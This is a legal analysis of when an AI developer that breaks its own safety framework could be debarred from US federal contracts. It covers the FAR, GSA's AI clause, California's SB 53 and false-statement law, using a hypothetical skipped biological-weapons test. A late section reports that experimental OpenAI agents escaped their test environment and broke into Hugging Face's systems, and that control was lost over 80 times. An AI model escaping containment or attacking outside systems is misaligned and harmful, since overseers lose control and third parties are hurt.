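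Agencies have treated missing tests as serious before. In 1984 the chipmaker National Semiconductor pleaded guilty to charges that it had skipped required tests on chips for military use and falsified records to hide it. The charges did not depend on any chip having failed, and the Defense Department then proposed to debar the company. But the department had a conviction to rely on, and the company had lied about the tests. A developer that skipped a test without lying about it would have done something less serious.

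A "history" of failure requires more than one lapse, though the lapses can all occur under the same contract. If the developer skipped the biological test for three models in a row, an official could rely on that pattern without needing internal emails as evidence. The complaint that OpenAI published no loss-of-control assessment for several successive models would allege a similar pattern if a federal contract had contained the promise, but no contract is publicly known to have done so.

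### The running example with and without a clause

The developer's current contract requires it to give the health agency access to its models, and it has done so. If the agency is unhappy about the skipped test, it can stop using the new model or decline to extend the contract when the year is up, but it can't point to a term that the developer violated. The chief executive's emails don't change this, because they prove a deliberate breach of a promise that isn't in the contract.

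Now suppose the contract includes this sentence: "The contractor will follow the version of its safety framework in force on the date of award for every model it supplies under this contract." The developer violated the contract when it supplied the untested model to the agency. If it had released the new model only to consumers and kept the agency on the old one, it would have breached its framework but not this clause.

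The emails now matter a great deal because they show the chief executive knowingly skipped the test. FAR section 9.406-5 lets an official attribute an officer's seriously improper conduct to the company if the officer acted in the course of their duties, so the sales team's ignorance does not help the company much.

An official would probably find the violation willful. The developer's best defense is that the chief executive knew about the framework but not about the clause, and so did not knowingly violate the contract. That argument has some merit, but the developer had agreed to the clause, and a chief executive who cancels a safety test without asking what the company has promised its customers is at least close to reckless.

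Whether the breach was serious enough to justify debarment is less certain. The developer skipped a test for a risk of mass death, which counts heavily against it. But the model worked, the agency's staff were unlikely to use it to build a weapon, and the agency has milder remedies. It could demand that the developer run the test, or end the contract for cause and record the failure where other agencies would see it. An official could reasonably decide either way. The case for debarment would be much stronger if the developer refused to run the test after the agency demanded it.

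### What GSA's AI clause requires

GSA's standard clause does not appear to contain a term like the one in the example.

The March draft would have required contractors to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, and to hand over existing documents, such as system cards, on request. It would also have let GSA run its own automated tests, including safety tests, and suspend use of a system until the contractor fixed any problems. It did not require contractors to have or follow a safety framework.

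GSA left the clause out of its March contract update after industry asked for more time to comment, and published a narrower revision in June. It issued the final version at the end of September, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately in new contracts and add it to existing ones at their discretion. The clause is a class deviation, so GSA can keep using it until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

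The final clause keeps the seven-day notice and the government's right to test. It also lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", without waiting for a performance problem. A contractor must report its own material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

If the health agency's contract contained this clause, skipping the biological test would not by itself violate the clause. The developer might have to notify the agency if the new model was more willing than the old one to help with weapons, since that could count as weaker guardrails. But the developer didn't run the test that would have shown this, so it could say it had no change to report. The agency could reply that the developer had chosen not to look. The agency's argument would be more appealing, but it would still need evidence that the guardrails had become weaker.

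The government's powers under the clause also weaken the case for debarment. An agency that can run its own tests on the model and switch it off the same day has less need to protect itself by excluding the developer from every federal contract.

### When keeping a framework could violate a contract

Under the March draft, a developer could have violated its contract by keeping a safety promise. The contractor would have had to license its system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not have refused a request because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies". The clause would have taken precedence over any of those policies that conflicted with it. GSA published the draft the same week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over similar terms.

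Suppose the developer's framework also promises a filter that blocks requests related to biological weapons. A scientist at the health agency, planning for a new vaccine, asks how a flu virus might mutate to spread more easily, and the filter blocks the question. The purpose is lawful and the refusal comes from the developer's own policy, so the developer has violated the contract. It could avoid this by switching off the filter for the agency, but that might breach its framework. An official could call the violation willful because the developer installed the filter on purpose.

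The draft did not require developers to retrain a model or change its weights. Baker Botts concluded that it targeted the controls added around a model, such as filters and instructions about permitted uses. A developer could have kept any refusals the model had learned in training, but that would have helped little if its framework relied on filters.

A developer might have avoided this conflict in two ways. GSA did not define "discretionary policies", so a developer covered by SB 53 could argue that its safeguards were not discretionary, since California requires it to follow its published framework. But the developer wrote the framework and can usually amend it, so the safeguards may still count as discretionary. The draft also let an agency and a contractor revise the license terms for a particular order, so they could have agreed to keep the filter. A developer with a strong negotiating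 position might have secured such an agreement, but a small reseller probably wouldn't have.

In a comment letter on the draft, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) objected that "any lawful use" included uses that violated public norms and vendors' safety policies. GSA narrowed the license in June. According to Crowell, the revised license covered only the purposes set out in the contract and the model's commercially available features. If the filter is part of the commercial product, a developer can argue that the agency bought the model with the filter included.

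The final clause is milder than the March draft, but Wiley reports that it still takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies and terms of service. Will's account does not mention a ban on refusals, but it quotes a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model respond to requests for facts or analysis, with priority for accuracy and objectivity. An agency could argue that a filter that blocks ordinary questions about viruses falls short of that duty. The developer could answer, probably correctly, that the duty allows a narrow filter against catastrophic misuse.

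Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the final version as a significant improvement. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying that it still left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor. The right to suspend a model at any time adds to that pressure, though a suspension under the clause is not a finding that the vendor violated anything.

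### Executive Order 14398 as a model

The order on contractors' diversity programs also shows how an administration could write a stricter AI clause. Koses (2026), in *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, set out the resulting contract text for GSA's staff. Under that text, contractors promise not to treat people differently because of race or ethnicity in hiring, promotions, training programs and similar activities. If a contractor or subcontractor breaks the promise, the government may cancel, terminate or suspend the contract and may declare the company ineligible for further contracts.

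The clause also gives the government ways to discover violations. Contractors must provide records when the contracting officer asks, and must report subcontractors' violations that they know or could reasonably know about. They must include the clause in subcontracts at every tier, except for work outside the United States. They also accept that compliance matters to the government's payment decisions, which is relevant to the False Claims Act.

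An AI version might read: "In connection with this contract, the contractor will follow its published safety framework and will provide its test records on request." In the running example, the right to records would have let the agency ask for the biological test results and find that there were none. The requirement to pass the clause down would help with resellers, since it would apply regardless of who handles government data. The opening words would limit the promise to work connected with the contract, so it probably wouldn't cover a model the developer never supplied to the government.

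Copying the whole scheme would also make violating the clause a cause for suspension, which an ordinary contract violation is not. An AI developer under a similar rule could lose access to new contracts while the agency was still investigating whether the developer had skipped the test.

Developers would find it hard to refuse. GSA told contracting officers that if a contractor would not agree to add the diversity clause to an existing contract, they should consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs or should end. Losing a contract this way is not debarment, but it would be a real threat to a developer with a $60 million agreement.

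The model set by Executive Order 14398 may not survive in its present form, because the order is being challenged in court. Presidents generally base such orders on a statute that lets them set policy for economical and efficient procurement, and courts have disagreed about how far it extends. Several blocked a 2021 order that required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Baker Botts notes that three federal appeals courts have applied the major questions doctrine, which demands clear authority from Congress for decisions of great significance, to presidential procurement orders. Because it concerns the quality of the product, a clause about the safety of the AI models an agency buys would be easier to defend against this kind of challenge than one that required a developer to follow its framework everywhere, including for models it never sells to the government.

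## When the breach violates a state AI law

A developer may have a legal duty to follow its safety framework even if no federal contract mentions it. California's SB 53 has required this of the largest developers since January 2026, so a developer that skips a promised test may be violating state law. But the FAR does not list violating a state AI law as a cause for debarment. Apart from the catch-all, an official's best option is the "any other offense" cause in paragraph (a)(5), which requires a conviction or a civil judgment.

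### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Such a developer therefore violates the Act if it publishes a framework and then ignores it.

The duty applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer in the running example has revenue of about $2 billion. We assume that its new model also exceeds the computing threshold, as a leading model in 2026 very likely would.

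The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The Act leaves the substance to the developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, states that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A rival that never promised a biological weapons test would probably not violate the Act by releasing a model without one. The developer in the running example did promise the test, and it concerns one of the risks the Act names, expert-level help in creating a biological weapon, so skipping it looks like a plain violation.

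The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million. The Act does not require proof that the developer meant to break its framework, so an accidental failure can also lead to a penalty. The Act doesn't define how to count violations, but one skipped test for one model looks like a single violation. The developer would then pay at most $1 million (0.05% of its annual revenue). Its contract with the health agency is worth 60 times that amount, so debarment would hurt it far more than the fine.

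Only the California attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project can complain about OpenAI in public, but neither it nor the health agency could sue the company under this Act.

The Act does make it easier for federal officials to find out about a breach. The head of safety testing in the running example is a "covered employee" because the job involves assessing the risk of serious incidents, so the developer may not punish that person for reporting a suspected violation of the Act to the attorney general or a federal authority. The attorney general may pass such a report on to the federal government. A debarring official could therefore receive the chief executive's emails before anyone filed a lawsuit.

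### Amendments, federal contracts and federal law

A developer can still change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year, and it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. The Act does not specify which version binds the developer in the meantime. A developer that rewrote its framework on Monday and released a model on Tuesday would argue that it complied with the framework in place on Tuesday. The 30-day period supports that argument because it allows a developer to make a change before publishing it. The attorney general could reply that the Act requires a developer to comply with a framework it has published, and the version published as of Tuesday still contained the old promise.

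The developer in the running example can't use this argument. The chief executive's email allowed one release without a test, but the Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a one-off exception in an email hardly fits that definition. If the email did amend the framework, the developer had to publish the change within 30 days and justify it, but it never did.

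SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. The health agency's contract does not mention testing, so the developer could have both run the test and performed the contract. If the contract had required delivery of the new model before there was time to run the test, the developer might have had an excuse for supplying the model to the agency without testing it, but not for releasing it to everyone else. The exception also appears not to cover an agency's contract with a reseller, since the developer is not a party to it.

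This exception also weakens the argument that SB 53 would have protected a developer's filters from GSA's March draft clause. If the contract forbade a filter, SB 53 would not have applied to the extent of the conflict, and the developer could not have relied on a state duty to keep the filter. A court would first have had to decide whether the contract forbade it.

The Act also does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. In November 2026 Singer, Bateman and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement it. An administration that objects to state AI laws may be reluctant to debar a company for breaking one.

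### What stays voluntary

A developer over the computing threshold but under the revenue threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to write or follow a framework. A developer whose models all fall below the computing threshold has no duties under SB 53. If the developer in the running example had earned $400 million last year, it could have skipped the same test without violating SB 53's framework requirement.

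Promises about smaller or different harms may be voluntary as well. The Act covers protocols for catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A promise to test for political bias probably does not become binding just because the developer put it in the same document, although the attorney general could argue that "its own frontier AI framework" means the whole document.

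OpenAI uses two frameworks, and it published the newer one to satisfy SB 53. If it broke a promise that appears only in the older *Preparedness Framework*, it could therefore argue that SB 53 did not apply. That argument is questionable, because the older document also contains protocols for catastrophic risks and OpenAI still relies on it.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have followed California. The important question for debarment is whether each law requires a developer to comply with its own framework or only to publish it.

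While New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was awaiting the governor's signature, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared it with the California law. That version of the New York bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer could have violated it while keeping every promise in its framework. New York then amended the law to bring it much closer to SB 53, and it now appears to follow California's rule that a large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework.

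Illinois's SB 315 is similar, so breaching a framework probably violates it too. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might discover a skipped test that nobody inside the company had reported, but the auditor's finding would not be a civil judgment. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, too late to cover a test that the developer skipped in 2026.

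Congress has not created a comparable duty. Several bills to regulate frontier AI were pending in early December 2026, but none had become law. Even if Congress passed one that required developers to follow their frameworks, a violation would not automatically be a cause for debarment under the FAR.

Congress could bypass the FAR's list by making violators ineligible in the statute itself. It did this in the Clean Air Act, which bars federal contracts at a facility where the owner committed certain crimes under the Act, until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the owner has corrected the problem. The eCFR's *OMB Guidelines to Agencies on Government-wide Debarment and Suspension (Nonprocurement)* (2024), which contains the rules for grants, calls this "disqualification" and distinguishes it from exclusions left to an official's discretion.

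### Is a penalty judgment a civil judgment?

To use paragraph (a)(5) against a developer that violated SB 53, an official would need a civil judgment for an offense that shows a lack of business integrity or honesty and "seriously and directly" affects the developer's present responsibility.

The civil judgment requirement is the easiest of these to meet once the attorney general has sued and won. *Subpart 9.4* currently defines a civil judgment as a court's "disposition of a civil action". That can be a verdict or a ruling, but also a settlement, a stipulation or any other outcome that makes the company civilly liable for the alleged wrong. A California court's order to pay an SB 53 penalty easily meets this definition.

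Before January 2025, the FAR defined a civil judgment as a judgment or finding of a "civil offense" by a court. That month, a rule in the Federal Register replaced this with a longer definition. *2 C.F.R. § 180.915* defines the term for grants in almost the same words as the new FAR definition, so an official would gain nothing on this point by using the grant rules.

Some settlements count, but probably not all. The definition requires the disposition of a civil action by a court, so it excludes an agreement that the developer signs before the attorney general files suit but includes a stipulated judgment, which the two sides negotiate and a judge approves. California's attorney general has used stipulated judgments to settle privacy cases, including a 2022 case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. If the attorney general drops a lawsuit after the developer pays, it is less clear whether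 the settlement counts, because no judge has ruled on or approved anything.

An official could reasonably count a stipulated judgment that orders a penalty as a civil judgment, even if the developer denies doing anything wrong. The FAR's definition of a civil judgment does not require an admission, whereas its definition of a conviction requires an admission of guilt when a case ends without a court's participation. A developer might object that a settlement in which it admits nothing does not create liability "for the complained of wrongful acts". The phrase "other disposition that creates a civil liability" gives that objection some support, because it suggests that a settlement must create liability too.

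### Is a framework breach an "offense"?

In legal usage, an offense is usually a crime. The Supreme Court relied on that usage in *Kellogg Brown & Root Services v. United States ex rel. Carter* (2015), when it held that "offense" in a wartime law on time limits for prosecution covered only crimes. Failing to follow a safety framework is not a crime under SB 53.

The FAR uses "offense" in a different setting. In *9.406-2 Causes for debarment*, paragraph (a)(1) refers to "a criminal offense", while paragraph (a)(5) refers only to an "offense". All of paragraph (a) also applies to civil judgments, which courts do not normally enter for crimes. The old definition's phrase "civil offense" also suggests that the word covers more than crimes. The agencies dropped that phrase in 2025 for consistency with the grant rules, and there is no sign that they meant to limit the paragraph to crimes.

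The developer's better argument is that a regulatory violation is too unlike the other items in paragraph (a), which include fraud, bid rigging, theft, bribery and falsification of records. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. On that reading, "any other offense" would cover a civil judgment for cheating customers but not one for failing to complete a safety procedure on time.

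An official could probably treat an SB 53 violation as an offense, because the paragraph already excludes harmless violations by covering only offenses that indicate a lack of integrity or honesty. But the question is unsettled enough that a debarred developer would raise it in court.

### Integrity and present responsibility

A judgment under SB 53 does not in itself show a lack of integrity, because a developer can owe a penalty for an unintentional breach. If an unnoticed software fault had stopped the biological test, the attorney general might still win, but the judgment would show poor controls and would be little evidence of whether the company was honest.

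The running example is different because the chief executive's emails show a deliberate choice. They contain no lie, so they are weak evidence of dishonesty. But the cause for debarment covers a lack of business integrity *or* honesty, and knowingly breaking a legal duty for commercial advantage fits poor integrity fairly naturally. The developer could reply that the chief executive saw the framework as company policy and did not realize that California had made it binding. That might be true, but it would be embarrassing for a company with $2 billion in revenue to admit.

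The official's evidence would also depend on how the case ended. If a judge found after a trial that the chief executive had knowingly skipped the test, the official could rely on that finding. But a stipulated judgment might record only that the developer agreed to pay $300,000 and denied wrongdoing. The official would still have a civil judgment, but would need the emails or other evidence to draw conclusions about the company from the violation.

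The violation must also directly affect present responsibility. It fairly clearly does in the running example, because the health agency received the untested model and relies on the same staff to test the next one. The connection would be weaker if the developer had released the model only as a consumer app and kept the agency on the previous model. An official could still argue that a company that ignores one safety commitment may ignore others, but that inference about the company's character is less directly connected to its government work.

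Whether the effect is serious depends partly on how long ago the violation happened. A lawsuit could easily take two years, and by then the developer might have run the test, replaced its chief executive and released three more models with all the promised tests. The agencies that wrote the January 2025 rule rejected a request to define "present responsibility", citing the Office of Management and Budget's 1987 conclusion that a definition was unnecessary. The official therefore has considerable discretion to decide whether an old violation still matters.

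An official who did not want to wait for a judgment could consider suspension. The suspension rules have a similar cause for other offenses, but they require adequate evidence instead of a conviction or civil judgment, and the emails might be enough. A suspension normally has to end within 12 months, or 18 at most, unless "legal proceedings" have begun. *Subpart 9.4* defines these as criminal proceedings and civil cases to which "the Government" is a party. In the FAR, "the Government" generally means the federal government, so a suit by California would probably not allow the suspension to continue past the limit.

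### What offerors must certify

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.209-5 Certification Regarding Responsibility Matters* (2020) requires a company bidding for a federal contract above a fairly low value to certify whether it has had certain judgments against it in the past three years. These are judgments for contract fraud, antitrust violations in bidding, and offenses such as theft, bribery, falsifying records and making false statements. The company must also certify whether a government body is currently charging it with any of these, in a criminal or civil case.

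The list closely follows the first three causes in paragraph (a), but it leaves out the "any other offense" category. A developer with an SB 53 judgment for skipping a test could therefore truthfully certify that it had no judgments of the kind listed. It might not be able to if the judgment were for a misleading statement, since the list includes false statements.

A larger contractor may also have to make a second disclosure, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.209-7 Information Regarding Responsibility Matters* (2018). It covers findings of fault in the past five years, but only in proceedings connected with a federal contract or grant. A separate, broader provision in the eCFR requires grant applicants to disclose civil judgments from the past three years for any offense that can lead to debarment under the grant rules. Those offenses include a category much like the FAR's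 "any other offense".

| Rule | Who must disclose | Would it cover an SB 53 judgment for skipping a test? |
|---|---|---|
| FAR 52.209-5 | Bidders for contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold | No, because the offense is not on the list |
| FAR 52.209-7 | Bidders with more than $10 million in active federal contracts and grants, when the new contract should exceed $750,000 | Only if the case was connected with a federal contract or grant and led to a payment of at least $5,000 |
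| 2 CFR 180.335 | Applicants for grants and other covered federal assistance | Yes, if the violation is an offense that shows a lack of integrity and seriously and directly affects present responsibility |

The two FAR provisions also treat settlements differently. A stipulated judgment can count as a civil judgment for debarment purposes even if the developer admits nothing. Under 52.209-7, a settlement has to be reported only if the developer acknowledged fault.

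These gaps matter because debarring officials learn of some cases through disclosures. Under the revised FAR text in Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk*, a contracting officer who learns of a civil judgment from the 52.209-5 certification must notify the agency's debarment office before awarding the contract. That notice isn't required if the bidder had nothing to certify.

The certification was briefly broader. An earlier rule, described in a Federal Register notice (2001), required bidders to certify whether they had violated tax, labor, environmental, antitrust or consumer protection laws in the previous three years. The government revoked it in December 2001. An SB 53 judgment might have counted as a consumer protection violation under that rule, and a similar rule today would bring many more state judgments to debarring officials' attention.

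### The running example after a judgment

Suppose the head of safety testing sends the emails to California's attorney general, who sues. A year and a half later, a judge finds that the chief executive knowingly released the model without the promised test and orders the developer to pay $700,000.

The developer is still bidding for Army work, but it does not have to report the judgment under 52.209-5. Its $60 million contract with the health agency puts it over the $10 million threshold in 52.209-7, but the lawsuit was about a public release, so it can probably leave the judgment out of that disclosure too. The Army's debarring official reads about the case in the news.

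The official now has a civil judgment, a good argument that the violation was an offense, and a judge's finding that is evidence of a lack of integrity. If the same chief executive still decides when models are ready for release, the official could reasonably conclude that paragraph (a)(5) applies. The developer could credibly argue that the paragraph was never meant to cover state regulatory penalties, and it is hard to predict which side a court would favor.

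If the developer had settled before the attorney general sued, the official could not use paragraph (a)(5), even with the same emails.

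## When the breach makes a statement false or misleading

The chief executive's emails in the running example show a deliberate breach but contain no lie. If the developer had lied about the test, a debarring official would have a more suitable cause than "any other offense", because paragraph (a)(3) names "making false statements". The official would still need a conviction or civil judgment, and someone would have to identify the statement and show it was false.

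### Broken promises and false statements

A promise mainly tells people what the speaker intends to do. The developer's promise to run the biological test was therefore false if the developer did not intend to run it when it published its framework. Skipping the test later did not make the promise a lie if the developer had meant to keep it.

Courts draw the same distinction in fraud cases. In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2016), the Second Circuit threw out a $1.27 billion penalty against Countrywide. The government had shown that Countrywide knowingly sold mortgages below the quality its contracts required, but not that it intended to do so when it signed the contracts.

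A company's later conduct is often evidence of what it originally intended. If the developer had tested its last four models for biological risk, its promise was almost certainly sincere. If it had published the promise but never hired anyone who could run the test, a court might well infer that it never intended to run it.

A framework also stays on a developer's website, where people still read it. After the chief executive wrote that the test could wait, the developer kept its statement online that it would test any new model before release. For the nine days until the launch, this statement no longer described what the developer intended to do. The table covers this and some other statements the developer might make.

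| Statement | False or misleading? |
|---|---|
| "Before we release any new model, we will test...", published when the developer meant it | No |
| The same sentence, still on the website after the chief executive's email | Arguably, as far as the new model is concerned |
| A release report that covers the other tests and omits the biological one | Only if readers would take the report to be complete |
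| "This model passed every test in our safety framework" | Yes |
| "We are confident that we comply with our framework" | Yes, if the person who approves the statement knows about the skipped test |

The developer in the running example published a report like the one in the third row. A report titled "Selected evaluations" would probably not mislead anyone, but one titled "Results under our safety framework" might, since a reader who knew about the promise would assume the developer had run the test and found nothing worth mentioning.

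### Deceiving the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has often treated a published policy as a description of what a company does, so a company that ignores its own privacy policy can be liable even if it wrote the policy in good faith.

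In a 2011 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook gave some apps a "verified" badge and told users it had checked the apps' security, when it had checked them no more than other apps. A developer that advertised an untested model as tested would be doing much the same thing.

The developer's best defense would probably be that the test did not matter to consumers. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals is unlikely to choose one because its developer tested it for biological weapons risk. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, so it would have an easier case if the developer had said outright that the model passed than if the developer's report had not mentioned the test.

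States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. A separate statute prohibits false and misleading advertising. In *People v. Hyundai*, a complaint against the carmaker, the California Attorney General cites the state's power under both laws to seek court orders and a civil penalty for each violation.

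The maximum penalty is generally $2,500 per violation, but one misleading marketing campaign can contain many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per misleading communication. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. These laws also apply to a developer whose revenue is too low for SB 53 to make its framework binding.

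SB 53 separately bars large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. It also bars all frontier developers, including smaller ones, from making such statements about catastrophic risks and how they manage them. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

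In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the good-faith exception would probably protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied with SB 53, because OpenAI's reading of the disputed sentence was defensible and it had disclosed the ambiguity. The exception might protect OpenAI less in the dispute over Astra, because a blanket statement that it complied would be hard to call reasonable if it never made the loss-of-control assessment it had said it makes.

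In the running example, suppose a reporter asks whether the new model went through biological testing. A spokesperson who knows nothing about the emails drafts the reply, "All our models go through the tests in our framework," and the chief executive approves it. The spokesperson acted in good faith, but the chief executive did not. A court would be unlikely to let the developer rely on the spokesperson's ignorance. The developer has now violated SB 53 a second time, this time by lying.

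### FTC orders and civil judgments

The FTC settles many deception cases with a consent order, in which the company agrees to stop the practice, usually without admitting anything. The commission, not a court, issues the order. Because no court disposes of a civil action, the order does not fit the FAR's definition of a civil judgment. The definition does include one kind of agency ruling, a final determination of liability under what is now called the Administrative False Claims Act. It does not mention FTC orders, which suggests that they do not count.

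Whether a deception case produces a civil judgment can depend on where the FTC brings it. In late 2024 the FTC settled allegations that Evolv had exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools, and that IntelliVision had made unsupported claims that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC took the Evolv settlement to federal court, so the resulting order is plausibly a civil judgment. It handled IntelliVision in its own administrative process, so a debarring official could not use that order under paragraph (a).

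A consent order can still lead to a judgment. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but a company that violates an order can face large civil penalties in court. Facebook settled the case that included the "verified" badges with a consent order in 2012. The Justice Department sued the company in 2019 for violating that order, and a federal judge approved a $5 billion settlement in 2020. Unlike the 2012 order, that settlement would meet the definition of a civil judgment.

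The separate cause for "unfair trade practices" covers import violations found by the International Trade Commission, but not deceiving customers. In *ClearCorrect Operating v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that the commission's authority over imported "articles" does not extend to digital data. An AI model that customers access over the internet therefore seems to fall outside this cause, even if its developer is foreign and its advertising is false.

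No agency is publicly known to have debarred a company solely because of an FTC deception case. Facebook's parent company, Meta, evidently stayed eligible, since GSA announced an arrangement in September 2025 for agencies to use its Llama models. Johnson & Johnson is also not publicly known to have lost its eligibility over the pelvic mesh judgment.

The closest case is Volkswagen, which the FTC sued in 2016 for advertising diesel cars as clean when they had software that cheated emissions tests. The company later had to reach an agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency, in 2019, to resolve its eligibility for federal contracts. But by then it had pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. The convictions explain the agency's interest better than the advertising case does.

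### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

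Fifteen state attorneys general then wrote to the company. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. They also said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter contains accusations and demands, not findings, so a debarring official could not rely on it as a conviction or civil judgment.

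California did not sign the letter and opened its own investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state served a subpoena at the end of September. California sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state asks for civil penalties, an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance.

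SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The state had earlier taken the position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That doesn't rule out a violation of SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which has no such threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

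California objects to two kinds of public assurance that it says OpenAI gave. One was that it monitored its models robustly, and the other was that it tested them in research environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. According to the state, OpenAI overlooked or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the complaint's introduction does not identify those policies.

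These assurances are easier to call false than a promise in a framework because they describe what OpenAI was already doing, so a court does not have to work out what the company intended two years earlier. But words like "robust" and "secure" are vague, and OpenAI could argue that no reasonable person took them as a guarantee that nothing would escape. The state's case would be stronger if OpenAI had made more specific claims, for example that staff watched every test around the clock.

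OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, accusing it of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Pointing out that other labs have also lost control of models is a fair response to the charge of carelessness, but a poor one to the charge of misleading the public, because a company that knows a problem is common has more reason not to promise that it is under control.

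Even if California won, a debarring official would not necessarily have a judgment for making false statements. A company can create a public nuisance without saying anything, and a practice can be "unfair" or "unlawful" without being deceptive. If the court imposed penalties only because the testing was dangerous, the official would have to rely on "any other offense". A settlement might not specify which conduct the penalties were for.

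The suit could affect OpenAI's federal bids before it ends. Under FAR 52.209-5, bidders certify whether they face pending charges of making false statements. OpenAI could argue that "misleading" is not the same as "false", and that the certification covers only serious offenses like the others on its list. Disclosing the suit would be the cautious choice, because a false answer would be a false statement to the federal government.

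The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, raises the same issue more sharply. It accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy while knowing that it was dangerous, particularly to children and vulnerable users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that one of the ten counts is for fraudulent misrepresentation, which generally requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, but a state court's judgment also counts for debarment. The suit is mainly about how OpenAI advertised a consumer product,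 so even a complete victory would not establish that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits also ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The FAR's definition of a civil judgment doesn't depend on who brought the case, so a judgment for a private plaintiff could count. As with California's suit, the official would have to check whether the court had found deception or some other violation.

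### False claims for government money

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. The company must pay up to three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the recovery, so the head of safety testing in the running example would have a financial reason to bring a case.

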